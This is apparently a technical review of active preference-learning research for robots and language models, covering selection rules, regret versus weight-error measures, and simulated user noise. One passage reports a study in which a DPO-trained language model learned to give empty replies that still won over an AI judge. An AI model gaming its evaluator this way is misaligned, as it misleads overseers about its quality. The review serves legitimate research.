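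| (1, 3, 3, 1) | .1 | 0 | 2 |
| (3, 1, 1, 3) | .1 | 2 | 0 |
| (3, 1, 3, 1) | .2 | 2 | 2 |

The correlation between training and test path error is 0. The correlation between weight error and test path error is .71, because half of the weight error comes from the two areas that matter in the test. Weight error also correlates perfectly with the average path error over both trips. If there were nine such pairs of areas and the test trip still depended on only one, the correlation of .71 would fall to .33. Weight error therefore predicts performance on a single trip poorly when most features are irrelevant to that trip, but it predicts performance over the whole site better.

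Local features may not be the only reason for the missing correlation. Wilde and colleagues drew the users' weights from all directions, including negative ones, so a route's total cost could be close to zero or negative. Because the path error is a ratio, it can then be very large, and a few such values can hide a relationship among the rest. The paper does not test this explanation.

### The 2022 experiments

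Wilde and Alonso-Mora ran a larger test on three robot problems:

- In the Dubins problem, a mobile robot trades off path length, jerk and closeness to people.
- The Driver problem is the four-feature driving simulation.
- In the Server problem, a robot arm serves drinks. Its eight features describe the choice of drink and how the arm moves past a pan and stove, and its trajectories come from a real robot.

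For each problem, they drew 100 weight vectors with entries between 0 and 1, picked some of them as users, and treated all 100 as possible estimates of each user's weights. They calculated a separate correlation for each combination of user and task. Repeating this with 40 random seeds gave 1,000 combinations per problem. They report both Pearson and Spearman correlations. Spearman correlation uses only the order of the values, so it is 1 whenever one measure always rises with the other.

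| Problem | Correlation | Mean Pearson | Median Pearson | Range of Pearson | Mean Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins | Alignment and relative reward | .41 | .43 | −.30 to .96 | .50 |
| Dubins | Training and test reward | .44 | .47 | −.50 to .97 | .45 |
| Driver | Alignment and relative reward | .45 | .50 | −.39 to .96 | .56 |
| Driver | Training and test reward | .48 | .47 | −.57 to .90 | .76 |
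| Server | Alignment and relative reward | .45 | .46 | −.06 to .87 | .42 |
| Server | Training and test reward | .80 | .91 | −.21 to 1.00 | .80 |

Wilde and Alonso-Mora conclude that neither alignment nor training reward is a reliable indicator. The ranges support this better than the means do. Even in the Server problem, where the median correlation between training and test reward was .91, higher training reward went with slightly lower test reward for some users and tasks.

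The table also allows alignment and training reward to be compared directly, since alignment is the same in every task. The two predict reward about equally well in the Dubins problem, while training reward predicts it much better in the Server problem. In the Driver problem, training reward has a negligible advantage on the Pearson correlation but a clear one on the Spearman. Testing behaviour in one task therefore worked at least about as well as comparing weights, but the large advantage found in 2020 appears in only one of the three problems.

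The average correlations conceal very different relationships between alignment and relative reward. The paper announces five categories but describes four:

- **Approximately linear.** Reward rises steadily with alignment, which is then a good indicator.
- **Underestimates.** Nearly every estimate with an alignment above .5 earns close to the best reward. The task is easy for that user, and alignment makes the estimates look worse than they are.
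- **Overestimates.** Reward stays low until the alignment is almost perfect. For one Dubins user, estimates with an alignment of about .95 had a relative reward below .25.
- **Unstructured.** Alignment gives almost no information about reward.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora normalised the relative rewards in each plot. If the normalisation sets the worst estimate to 0 and the best to 1, the figure of .25 means that the estimate is among the worse ones for that user, not that the robot collects a quarter of the possible reward. In a task where the worst estimate loses only 8% of that reward, an estimate at .25 loses 6%.

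Results from learned estimates can look like the second category. In Wilde and colleagues' scale-feedback simulations of a driving problem with ten features, maximum regret selection with ordinary choices reached an average alignment of only .67 after 20 questions, but the average relative reward was already .96.

### Why the same simulator gave .92 and .48

Both papers used the four-feature driving simulation, but the correlation between training and test behaviour fell from .92 in 2020 to .48 in 2022, while the correlation between weights and behaviour rose from .28 to .45. The 2022 paper does not explain why the figures differ. Apart from the arithmetic, the explanations below are inferences from the differences between the two set-ups.

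The most likely cause is that the earlier test pooled its users. Wilde and colleagues report one coefficient for what appears to be all 8,000 pairs of user and estimate, whereas Wilde and Alonso-Mora computed one for each user and task and then averaged them. Some users are easier to please than others in every scene. Pooling them therefore produces a correlation between scenes, even if training errors don't predict which estimate is better for a given user.

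The following invented example has one easy user, one hard user and four estimates for each. The weight errors are the same for both.

| Estimate | Weight error | Easy user, training | Easy user, test | Hard user, training | Hard user, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | .2 | 0 | .1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 3 | .1 | .1 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | .2 | .1 | .1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Within each user, the test path error has a correlation of 1 with the weight error and 0 with the training path error. Pooling the two users changes these correlations to .10 and .99. Pooling can therefore produce both differences between the papers.

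A researcher choosing between two estimates of the same passenger's weights needs the correlation for that passenger, while a company that wants to know which customers' cars will behave badly can use the pooled correlation.

The test scenes may also have differed more from one another in 2022 than in 2020, when only the other vehicle's initial state changed. The 2022 paper describes its tasks as randomly generated, and some of the driving tasks were trivial for most of the users shown, with nearly all estimates earning close to the optimal reward. When almost every estimate earns the same reward, a few exceptions determine the correlation. This could explain why training reward became a worse predictor, but not why alignment became a better one.

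The range of weights also differed. The 2020 users could have negative weights, and Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that some of these preferences are irrational, such as wanting the car not to follow the road. Estimates that reverse a user's preferences are likely to do badly in every scene, and such extreme cases strengthen a Pearson correlation. With weights between 0 and 1, all estimates at least agree on which features are good and which are bad. But the wider range in 2020 should also have strengthened the correlation for the weight error, and that correlation was the weaker of the two.

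Normalisation probably matters only when data are pooled. For one user in one task, the path error, the absolute regret and the ordinary relative reward are all linear functions of the true cost, so their Pearson correlations with any other variable differ only in sign. The inverted relative reward, used when rewards are negative, is an exception because it is nonlinear. Across users, however, the path error is divided by a different best cost for each user. A user whose best cost is close to zero has very large errors in all scenes and can dominate the pooled correlation.

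Part of the conflict also comes from the choice of coefficient. In the 2022 driving problem, the Spearman correlation between training and test reward had a mean of .76 and a median of .83. An estimate that did better in training usually did better in testing too, though not by a proportional amount. Choosing between estimates depends on their order, so .48 makes training reward look less useful than it was.

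Computing the 2020 correlations separately for each user would test whether pooling explains the difference. If the correlations stayed near .9, the difference would have to come from the scenes or the range of weights.

### Measuring error on several tasks

Wilde and Alonso-Mora recommend several test tasks, and a simple model gives an idea of how much these would help. Suppose the errors in any two tasks have the same spread and a correlation of r. The average error over k tasks then has a correlation of

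r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

with the error in a new task. If r is .48, five tasks raise the correlation from .48 to .63, and no number of tasks can raise it above .69. The rest of the variation is specific to the new task. Predicting average performance is easier. The average error over five tasks has a correlation of .82 with the average over five others.

Averages can miss rare failures. If a learned function fails badly in one task out of 100, five randomly chosen tasks will include no such failure 95% of the time. Wilde and Alonso-Mora therefore also suggest choosing test tasks adversarially, by searching for the task where the learned function's error is largest. This search is possible in a simulation because the true weights are known. They note that the search could bound the error in any test task, which random tests cannot do.

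Such a bound would hold only for the tasks the search covered, and only if the search found the worst one. It also requires limits on the features, because without them there is always a task with a larger loss. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove a related result for test data. A sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low worst-case regret, but for any fixed test error there are realistic data distributions under which regret can still be high. They attribute this mainly to the change in the distribution of situations when a system optimises its behaviour. More test cases from the original distribution do not remove that problem.

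Wilde and Alonso-Mora also propose using the test tasks to improve the estimate. Many weight vectors may earn the same reward in training, so one could search among them for the vector with the best worst-case result in the test tasks. They have not tested this idea. The training trip in the four-area example contains no information about the user's preferences between areas 3 and 4, so the search could not recover them and could at most choose a compromise.

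### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated either correlation test, but several have varied the tasks in related ways. The closest is *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025), whose system learns from demonstrations instead of comparisons, in grids where each square has a reward. The paper compares a rule that seeks information about the rewards with rules that seek information about regret.

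In a 10 × 10 grid with only two possible starting squares, a regret-based rule that gave more weight to frequently visited squares reached zero regret by its 50th query, when the reward-based rule's regret was still above zero. In an 8 × 8 grid where the system could start anywhere, both kinds of rule were about equally good at learning the rewards and reducing regret. This fits the four-area example, in which weight error predicted the average result over all trips but not the result of a single trip. However, the grids also differed in size and in how often the demonstrator made mistakes, so the starting squares alone may not explain the different results. Bajgar and colleagues also measured uncertainty about the rewards, which is not the same as distance from the true rewards.

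*Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) varied the environments used for the questions. The system learned 10 simulated users' terrain preferences on one map and then planned routes on three others. The average true reward on these test maps was 4.54% below the best possible when all the questions concerned the original map, and 0.70% below when the system could also change the terrain in its questions. The share of states in which the robot chose the best action rose from 92% to 98%.

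Varying the environment did not help every method. On street maps, it increased the shortfall from 0.62% to 3.49% for a simpler method that planned with the average of the belief. Varying the environment helps only if the environments can reveal something about the weights and the system shows paths that reveal it. The later CRED study compared chosen environments with random ones, but it measured the correlation between learned and true rewards rather than regret, so it does not show which measure predicts behaviour.

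*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) reports results across tasks more directly, by giving the regret for each of 50 small grids with lava to avoid. Some of these grids were not used in the teaching. Comparisons, corrections and demonstrations each achieved an average regret of 0.000. Because regret cannot be negative, there was practically none in any single grid, including those held out. Feedback that only stops the robot left an average regret of 0.188, and the per-grid figures show that this regret was spread over many grids.

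Tests like these are practical in small grids, where the best policy is easy to find. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses environments where training any policy is resource-intensive and finding the best one is intractable, so it instead measures how similarly the learned and true rewards rank a set of trajectories. The paper presents it as an advantage that the measure covers all the trajectories, not only those ranked highest. As with choice accuracy, however, a function can score well by ordering hundreds of poor trajectories correctly, even if it reverses the top two.

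## Simulations of question selection as the number of features grows

The correlations above come from random estimates of the weights, without any learning. To compare selection rules, researchers run the whole query loop on simulated users and record how quickly the error falls. The choice of rule matters most when there are many features, because each answer then removes a smaller share of the uncertainty about the weights.

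A two-way answer provides at most one bit, however many weights the system has to learn. Suppose the system's estimate must be within 20 degrees of the true direction, which means an alignment of at least .94. After k answers, the system can return at most 2ᵏ different estimates, one for each possible sequence of answers. Every possible direction must lie within 20 degrees of at least one of these estimates. This takes at least 7 answers with 4 features, 25 with 15 features, and 32 with 19 features. These minimums assume perfect questions and no wrong answers.

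More features also spread the system's sample of weight vectors more thinly. If the system draws 200 random directions, the closest is typically about 15 degrees from the true weight vector with 4 features and about 54 degrees with 19. Getting one within 20 degrees takes roughly 100 random directions with 4 features and more than a billion with 19. A system that draws a new sample from its belief after each answer can gradually concentrate on the right region, but one that keeps its original sample cannot.

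Searching for a good question also takes more computation as features are added, because more features require more varied trajectories and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of trajectories. For example, 200 trajectories form 19,900 pairs, while 2,000 form almost 2 million.

### Information gain against volume removal

In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules on four simulated tasks: an abstract linear system, a car driving near another vehicle, a robot that tosses an object towards baskets, and a robot arm that reaches for a goal among obstacles. They drew weights for 100 users from all directions. After each answer, they sampled 100 weight vectors from the belief, computed the alignment of each, and averaged the results.

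Choosing questions by information gain led to significantly faster learning in all four tasks. The paper plots the alignment after each question but gives no numerical values, so the size of the advantage is hard to state precisely. Both rules chose from a ready-made list of 500,000 random pairs. Information gain still did better without the list, when Bıyık and colleagues used each rule to construct trajectories freely. They tested this in every task except reaching, where the search would have taken too long.

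Letting users answer "about equal" sped up learning under both rules. This could be because users made fewer wrong choices or because the new answer is itself informative. To find out which, Bıyık and colleagues reran the simulations and discarded every "about equal" answer. This slowed learning in the driving, tossing and reaching tasks, so the answers themselves were useful there, but it made very little difference in the linear system. The option also helped when the smallest difference users could perceive varied from user to user and the system had to learn this threshold.

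Bıyık and colleagues used the same simulations to test the rule for when to stop asking. They tuned the cost of a question on 100 users and applied the rule to 100 others. The rule ended the questions close to the point where the total information gained, minus the total cost, was highest. That score is calculated from the same quantities as the rule, so the result does not show whether the robot would have behaved well by then.

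The driving, tossing and reaching tasks have only four features each. They are good evidence that information gain beats volume removal on small problems, but they do not test how either rule performs with many features. Alignment also does not measure how much of the extra accuracy would have changed the robot's behaviour.

### Maximum regret against information gain

Wilde and colleagues tested both questions in 2020. They compared maximum regret selection with information gain on three tasks, measured weight error and path error, and repeated each experiment 200 times with 10 queries per run. The tasks were the four-feature driving problem, the extended driving problem with about 12 features, and the navigation problem with 19 features.

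| Task | Features | Weight error | Path error, maximum regret | Path error, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 4 | Lower for information gain | Lower between queries 2 and 8 | Slightly lower at queries 9 and 10 |
| Extended driving | About 12 | Little progress under either rule | Mean and median close to 0 by query 8 | Median about .05 at query 10, upper quartile up to .2 |
| Navigation | 19 | Equally poor under both rules | 0 in nearly all runs after 5 queries, mean about .05 | Median 0 at query 8, mean about .15 |

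In the four-feature task, information gain found better weights, but both rules led to about equally good behaviour. In the larger tasks, neither rule had a clear advantage in weight error, but one had clearly lower path error, so a researcher who measured only weight error would have concluded that the choice of rule made no difference.

The large weight errors in the navigation task were mostly unavoidable. Ten answers allow at most 1,024 different estimates, and with 19 features no set of 1,024 directions comes within 49 degrees of every possible user's weights. No selection rule could therefore have guaranteed an alignment above about .65. Finding the best path required much less information. Depending on the start and goal, the sampled weights led to only 5 to 32 distinct paths, and identifying one of 32 equally likely paths takes 5 bits.

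In extended driving, information gain improved at first but stalled after the sixth query. Wilde and colleagues suggest it was converging to a local optimum. They say its performance deteriorates as the number of features grows, while maximum regret still performs well.

### How much the design explains

Extended driving is the best evidence for that account because it keeps the scene and changes the features. The navigation task also differs from driving in that its features belong to particular places, its planner works on a grid, and it offers few paths. No experiment in the paper increases the number of features step by step while holding everything else fixed.

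The navigation result is less impressive than 19 features might suggest, because there were only five paths to compare. Five paths form ten pairs, so ten queries cover them all, and a knockout tournament with error-free answers would find the best path in four comparisons. With 32 paths, such a tournament would take 31, so selecting questions well matters more. But both rules chose from the same paths, so the small set alone cannot explain why one did better.

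In the two driving tasks, maximum regret used only 200 sampled weight vectors. That is a small sample for the 12 or so features of extended driving, and it may miss paths that are best for only a narrow range of weights. The good results suggest that the sample included most of the paths that mattered, but they don't show that 200 samples would be enough for a problem with many more features.

In the driving tasks, information gain used random trajectories and maximum regret used the best trajectories. This difference does not explain the results, because information gain did no better with the best trajectories. Information gain did have the advantage that the simulated users followed the noisy choice model it assumes, whereas maximum regret assumed that users were right 85% of the time, however similar the trajectories were.

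In navigation, information gain had found the best path for at least half of the users after eight queries, so its mean error of .15 came from a minority with large errors. Best paths whose cost is close to zero may also have inflated some of those errors.

A more basic objection is that maximum regret targets path error and is then judged on path error. This is not circular if the user cares about path error, since a rule that targets it should then do better. But the score covers only the scene in which the system asked its questions. In the driving tasks, path error in one scene predicted path error in others, so the advantage probably carries over. Maximum regret had its clearest advantage in the navigation task, but path error there did not predict path error in other scenes, so that result is not evidence that the rule would do well in them.

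### Choosing questions for a different setting

Ellis and colleagues address this objection with a rule that scores questions by how well the answers would determine the reward in the setting where the robot will work. They compared the rule with information gain on three tasks, using simulated answers, about 95% of which agreed with the true reward.

The first task had 15 synthetic features. Each varied independently around zero in the questions, but in the target setting 10 of them were always close to −1 or 1. Across 50 random users, the versions of the rule built on log-likelihood and on ρ-projection both significantly outperformed information gain on both measures. Each version was best on the measure it targeted.

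In the second task, a robot arm had to learn where to hold a spoon for a patient. The questions showed one model of arm, and the system then had to apply the reward to a different one. The reward was the negative distance to an unknown goal position, so it was not a weighted sum of fixed features. Three versions of the rule, including one built on the EPIC distance, beat information gain on all three measures.

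The third task used Reddit comments. The system asked about comments on veterinary questions and then had to judge comments on philosophy. The 50 users were simulated, each as a random weighting of features that measured sentiment, readability and relevance. The new rule performed best again, but its log-likelihood version eventually did best even on the measure that the ρ-projection version targets. Ellis and colleagues suggest that this may be because the rule chooses one question at a time. Matching the rule to the measure is therefore a good default, but it doesn't always give the best result.

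Overall, they report improvements of up to 85% over information gain. Part of this may be because the new rule could use examples from the target setting when choosing questions, and information gain could not. A version of information gain restricted to what matters in the target setting would have been a fairer comparison.

Ellis and colleagues did not test maximum regret. They acknowledge that it finds the best trajectory faster than information gain, but object that it needs a way to compute the best trajectory for any candidate reward. This is a strong objection when each candidate requires hours of training. It matters little in the Reddit task, where finding the best comment under given weights only requires scoring every comment on a list. A direct comparison was possible there and would have been informative.

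### Designing the scene

CRED, the method by Tung and colleagues, spends computation on planning so that it can search more selectively. It draws weight vectors from the belief, keeps a few that point in very different directions, and plans the best trajectory for each. It then shows the pair of trajectories with the highest information gain. Maximum regret uses similar candidates but scores them differently.

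CRED also searches over environments. If the only route to a customer crosses grass, no question on that map can reveal how much the customer minds gravel. CRED can generate a hypothetical version of the same street with a different surface and use it in a question. It models how informative each environment is likely to be, evaluates a promising one, updates the model and repeats.

Tung and colleagues simulated 10 users on three tasks, deliberately giving the users different weights. Accuracy here is CRED's correlation between true and learned rewards, which behaves like a weight measure.

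| Task | What CRED could change | Final accuracy | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft | Wind strength | .998 | 95% accuracy within 4 |
| Carrying coffee over a table | Positions of objects | .979 | 95% accuracy within 10 |
| Delivering food by street | Surfaces of roads | .906 | About 16 to converge |

CRED finished ahead of a method that chooses queries from random trajectories by information gain in all three tasks. It also beat a method that plans with the average of the belief and adds random exploration. That second method levelled off at about 60% accuracy and produced no informative queries after about the eighth query.

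Removing either the varied weights or the designed environments made CRED slower or less accurate. Choosing environments at random was usually worse than designing them, even when both methods tried the same number of environments. In the delivery task, however, random trajectories in random environments were competitive. Those trajectories did not have to reach the customer, so they covered a wider range of feature values. People in a later user study also found them harder to interpret.

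These results support designing the environment when the aim is accurate weights. They do not show that CRED beats maximum regret, which was not a baseline, or that CRED's remaining errors are harmless. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it must plan a new set of trajectories for every environment it considers. Tung and colleagues suggest evaluating environments in parallel.

### Leaving fewer weights to learn

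Another way to reduce the problem is to ask only about features that earlier teaching left unclear. Merker and colleagues studied a robot arm that first receives 10 demonstrations from a simulated person and then asks comparison questions. Each of two scenes had eight candidate features, four of them relevant, and the demonstrations neglected one or two of those four.

A standard system treats the demonstrations as evidence about all eight weights. If the person ignored the distance to a bystander, the system may infer that this distance is unimportant and then use its first queries to correct the mistake. Merker and colleagues instead propose an informed prior, a starting belief that keeps the evidence from the demonstrations about well-taught features, discards it for neglected features, and holds the weights on irrelevant features near zero. The system identifies neglected features from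 the variation in the demonstrations and uses a language model to identify irrelevant ones. Queries chosen by ordinary information gain then concentrate on the one or two weights that are still uncertain.

Across 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the informed prior yielded an average of 13.0% more normalised reward than the standard system after 5 queries and 11.3% more after 10. The largest gap was 30.8%, after 4 queries in a scene where the demonstrations neglected both the distance to a person and whether a sharp utensil pointed at that person. The score depends on the trajectories that the learned weights rank highest, so these gains reflect better behaviour.

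Most of the advantage seems to come from discarding misleading evidence. A version that only held the irrelevant weights near zero did better than the standard system but worse than the full method. The full method also uses a bell-shaped approximation to represent beliefs. Adding only this approximation to the standard system made it worse, so the approximation cannot explain the gain.

The informed prior depends on correctly identifying which features the teacher neglected. If the system wrongly lists a well-taught feature as neglected, it discards good evidence and starts with a lower reward. The experiments used only five random seeds and eight features, and Merker and colleagues leave larger sets to future work. The method could be more valuable with 50 features than with eight, but only if the system can still identify the neglected ones.

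They also simulated users who, after an explanation from the robot, attended only to the neglected features. This helped at first, but with one neglected feature, the reward peaked after a few queries and then declined. The answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others, and as its weight grew, the limit on the length of the weight vector forced the other weights to shrink. Focusing on a few features is useful early on, but later questions need to cover trade-offs with the rest.

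### Neural-network rewards

Neural-network rewards have far more parameters than any of the weighted sums above. A small network with two hidden layers of 64 units has 4,096 weights between those layers alone. A system would need a table with almost 17 million entries to describe how uncertainty about any two of those weights is related.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, reduce the problem to 200 dimensions. They first train the network briefly on a small set of comparisons and record how its parameters change. The main directions of change define a subspace, and the system then learns only where in this subspace the parameters should lie:

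θ = θ* + Az.

Here θ is the list of all network parameters, θ* is their value after the initial training, z is a list of 200 numbers, and A is a fixed matrix that converts z into changes to those parameters. The system represents its belief about z as a Gaussian distribution and updates it after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. The covariance matrix, which records the uncertainty in z, now has 200 × 200 = 40,000 entries. Each update uses only the latest answer, so the system does not have to retrain on earlier ones.

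Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 control tasks, including simulated walking, a robot hand and mazes, with 60 queries per task. It predicted held-out comparisons as well as or better than four other ways of tracking uncertainty. It trained about 5 times as fast as a set of five networks and more than 40 times as fast as the slowest method. Sixty answers cannot determine 200 numbers precisely, so its accuracy suggests that many directions in the subspace have little effect on the choices.

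Information gain was the only selection rule under which all five methods did at least as well as they did with random questions. At least one method did worse than with random questions under each of two common alternatives, which are to choose questions on which sampled networks disagree or questions whose predicted answer is most uncertain. The second alternative, like volume removal, can favour questions that compare equally good options.

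The differences in prediction hardly affected behaviour. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the learned rewards, all the methods performed similarly, matching or falling slightly below policies trained on the true reward. Better log-likelihood therefore meant less training time and perhaps fewer questions, but it did not clearly improve the robot's behaviour. It is unclear whether the method would work for the very large reward models used with language models. Its single bell-shaped belief is also a poor fit for a group with conflicting preferences, and none of the methods predicted well in a test with answers from many people.

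### Active and random selection for language models

Developers of language models use comparisons to learn which replies people prefer. Some train a separate reward model to score replies, while others use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model itself to make the preferred replies more likely. Either way, the language model can generate many varied replies to compare, so choosing among them at random may already produce informative comparisons.

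*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with DPO on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Its active rule first picks the prompts on which the model is most uncertain what to write, then the pairs of replies with the largest predicted difference in reward. Other AI models acted as judges and supplied the preferences. The table gives some of the results for training models to be harmless, averaged over three runs. The win rate is how often the judge prefers the trained model's reply to the reply the model gave before DPO. The benchmark change is the change in general ability scores, in percentage points.

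| Judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Benchmark change, random | Benchmark change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | .851 | .664 | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | .609 | .615 | +1.18 | +0.29 |
| DeBERTa | Qwen3-1.7B | .979 | .967 | −5.33 | −2.07 |
| Beaver | Gemma-2B | .549 | .759 | −9.55 | +0.06 |

Active selection had no consistent advantage, and each round of selection and training took 20.2 times as long as with random selection. It helped mainly where training was unstable. With random selection, some runs using Gemma-2B and the Beaver judge lost much of their general ability, and the benchmark change had a standard deviation of 15.9 points. Active selection avoided these losses, but three runs are too few to measure such rare failures well.

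The win rate was also a poor measure of error. In one example with the same model and judge, the average reply was 206 characters long at first, but by step 500 all 16 sampled replies were empty, and the win rate was above .70. The model had learned to exploit a fault in the judge, as a planner can exploit a mistake in a learned cost function. Comparing selection rules by win rate alone could therefore favour the rule that leads the model to exploit the judge fastest.

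These results count against only one active rule. Pairs with a large predicted difference are useful when the prediction is wrong, because the answer then corrects a serious mistake. *ActiveDPO* (2025) points out that as the predictions improve, such pairs increasingly just confirm them. It also says that active methods should perform alike when the answers are very noisy. In its experiments, the best training data depended on the model, and the dataset that worked best for one version of Gemma-2B was the worst for another.

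Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, recommend moderate differences in reward combined with a wide variety of replies. They select comparisons by Fisher information, a measure of how much an answer should narrow down the parameters, and apply it only to the last layer of the reward model. For a single feature under the noisy choice model, this information is

p(1 − p)x²,

where x is the difference in the feature and p is the probability of picking the better reply. Two identical replies have an x of 0 and provide no information. If the difference is very large, p is close to 1 and the answer is a foregone conclusion. With a weight of 1, the information is highest when x is 2.4 and people pick the better reply about 92% of the time. Shen and colleagues report that their method outperformed other selection methods on several language models and datasets.

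Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, instead favour nearly tied pairs, because they aim to predict the preferred reply in every pair. Suppose the system estimates one reward difference as 3 ± 2 and another as 0.5 ± 1. The first estimate is less precise, but its sign is already clear. The second difference could be positive or negative, so their rule selects that pair.

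Zhao and Jun prove that, in a simple case with d unrelated pairs, one of which has a small reward difference of ε, their rule needs a number of answers proportional to d + 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. For a rule that reduces all uncertainties equally, the number is proportional to d/ε². With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, these formulas give 200 and 10,000, a 50-fold difference. Zhao and Jun also report more accurate reward models than existing methods produce on real and synthetic data, but they leave open how this accuracy affects the language model trained afterwards.

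Whether near-ties deserve so much attention depends on the measure of error. Zhao and Jun object to regret because a reward model can identify the best of three replies, and so have no regret, while ranking the other two wrongly. That error matters if the reward model must rank replies of every quality during training. If it only has to select the best reply, settling a near-tie takes many answers for little gain. When two replies differ in reward by .1, people pick the better one only 52.5% of the time, so it would take about 1,100 independent answers for the majority to be right with 95% probability. Choosing the wrong reply would lower the reward by only .1.

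## How reliably simulated users answer the questions

People often get near-ties wrong, and selection rules differ in how many near-ties they ask about. Simulations estimate the damage with the noisy choice model. The ease of a question is the probability that this model picks the option the true weights favour:

ease = 1 / (1 + exp(−D)),

where D is how much more reward the better option has under the true weights. Ease is .5 when the options tie and approaches 1 as D grows. An ease of .84 corresponds to a D of 1.7, and an ease of .94 to a D of 2.8.

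When Wilde and colleagues compared information gain with maximum regret selection, they calculated how easy the questions were. The last two columns convert their averages into wrong answers.

| Task | Ease, information gain | Ease, maximum regret | Wrong answers in 10, information gain | Wrong answers in 10, maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | .84 | .94 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Extended driving | .92 | .96 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
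| Navigation | .99 | .99 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the driving task, the first question was very easy under both rules. By the third, the median ease under information gain had fallen to .9 and the spread had widened considerably. The median stayed higher under maximum regret throughout, though the mean dipped at questions 4, 8 and 10.

### Why questions get harder as learning converges

D equals the distance from the true weights to the comparison's boundary, where the two options tie, multiplied by the length of the difference between the options' feature vectors. A question is useful only if its boundary separates weight vectors that are still plausible. As learning proceeds, these vectors concentrate around the true one, so the boundary of a useful question has to pass closer to the true weights, and D shrinks.

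Suppose the feature difference has length 10 and two candidates of length 1 remain, one of them true. If they are 20 degrees apart and the boundary runs midway between them, D is 10 × sin 10° = 1.7 and the ease is .85. If they are only 5 degrees apart, D falls to .44 and the ease to .61. The system could compensate by finding options whose features differ more, but what the robot can do limits how much they can differ.

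Hard questions at this stage may do little harm, because the robot loses little by choosing the wrong one of two nearly tied paths. Wilde and colleagues interpret the dips under maximum regret as a sign that learning was close to convergence. But harder questions alone don't show that learning is converging. In extended driving, the questions under information gain also became harder from the seventh onwards, probably because learning had stalled.

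Maximum regret selection tends to produce large differences in reward as a by-product, because it shows two paths that each do badly under the weights for which the other is best. A person whose weights are close to either set therefore tends to see one good path and one much worse one.

This is only a tendency, because the rule as first defined uses the ratio of costs, while ease depends on the difference, D. Paths that cost .1 and .3 have a ratio of 3, but D is only .2 and the ease is .55. Paths that cost 100 and 103 have a ratio of 1.03, but D is 3 and the ease is .95.

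### Wrong answers under volume removal

Bıyık and colleagues had already counted wrong answers in their 2019 comparison of information gain with volume removal. They ran each task twice, once with a forced choice between two trajectories and once with "About Equal" as a third answer. The table gives the average counts per user.

| Task | Rule | Wrong, forced choice | Wrong, with "About Equal" | "About Equal" answers |
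|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | Information gain | 2.8 | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| Linear system | Volume removal | 6.0 | 2.8 | 11.4 |
| Driving | Information gain | 3.5 | 1.7 | 9.0 |
| Driving | Volume removal | 5.3 | 2.2 | 11.0 |
| Tossing | Information gain | 3.3 | 1.3 | 8.8 |
| Tossing | Volume removal | 5.6 | 2.0 | 10.7 |
| Reaching | Information gain | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.1 |
| Reaching | Volume removal | 5.1 | 2.1 | 11.3 |

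With a forced choice, volume removal produced 1.5 to 2.1 times as many wrong answers as information gain. Wilde and colleagues put the accuracy under information gain at 87%, which implies about 25 questions per user. With that many questions, the accuracy under volume removal would be between 76% and 80%.

The difference was largest early on, and Bıyık and colleagues partly attribute the faster learning under information gain to it. An early mistake can do a lot of harm because it distorts the belief that the system uses to choose every later question.

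They give no counts for random questions, but report that information gain did slightly better than random selection. If random questions were nearly as easy as those chosen by information gain, most of the gap in the table comes from volume removal choosing unusually hard questions, not from information gain choosing unusually easy ones. That would fit volume removal's known tendency to choose questions with tied options. The journal version, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, repeats the comparison with volume removal but omits the one with random selection.

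### The "About Equal" answer

To simulate the third answer, Bıyık and colleagues build on a 1977 choice model by Krishnan. It adds one parameter, δ, for the smallest difference in reward that the person can perceive. The three probabilities are

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − (R(A) − R(B))))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − (R(B) − R(A))))

P("About Equal") = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B).

The three probabilities always add up to 1. If δ is 0, "About Equal" has a probability of 0 and the other two probabilities are those of the ordinary noisy choice model. If δ is 1, as in most of these simulations, and the rewards are equal, each option has a probability of 1/(1 + e), or about 27%. "About Equal" then has a probability of 6.39 × .27 × .27, or about 46%.

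| Difference in reward, D | Wrong, forced choice | Picks the better | Picks the worse | "About Equal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 27% | 27% | 46% |
| 1 | 27% | 50% | 12% | 38% |
| 2 | 12% | 73% | 5% | 22% |
| 3 | 5% | 88% | 2% | 10% |

In the first row neither option is better, so the 50% is simply the chance of picking either one.

Despite its name, δ marks a gradual change in answers rather than a sharp threshold. When the difference in reward equals δ, the person names the better option exactly half the time, and when it is twice as large, the person still answers "About Equal" 22% of the time. Under the model, people also pick one of two identical trajectories 54% of the time, which is implausible because a real passenger would probably notice that both drives were the same.

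People may differ in δ. Someone with a δ of 2 would call a tie "About Equal" 76% of the time, compared with 46% for someone with a δ of 1. When Bıyık and colleagues gave each simulated user a random δ between 0 and 2, the system learned faster when it was given each user's δ than when it had to infer it.

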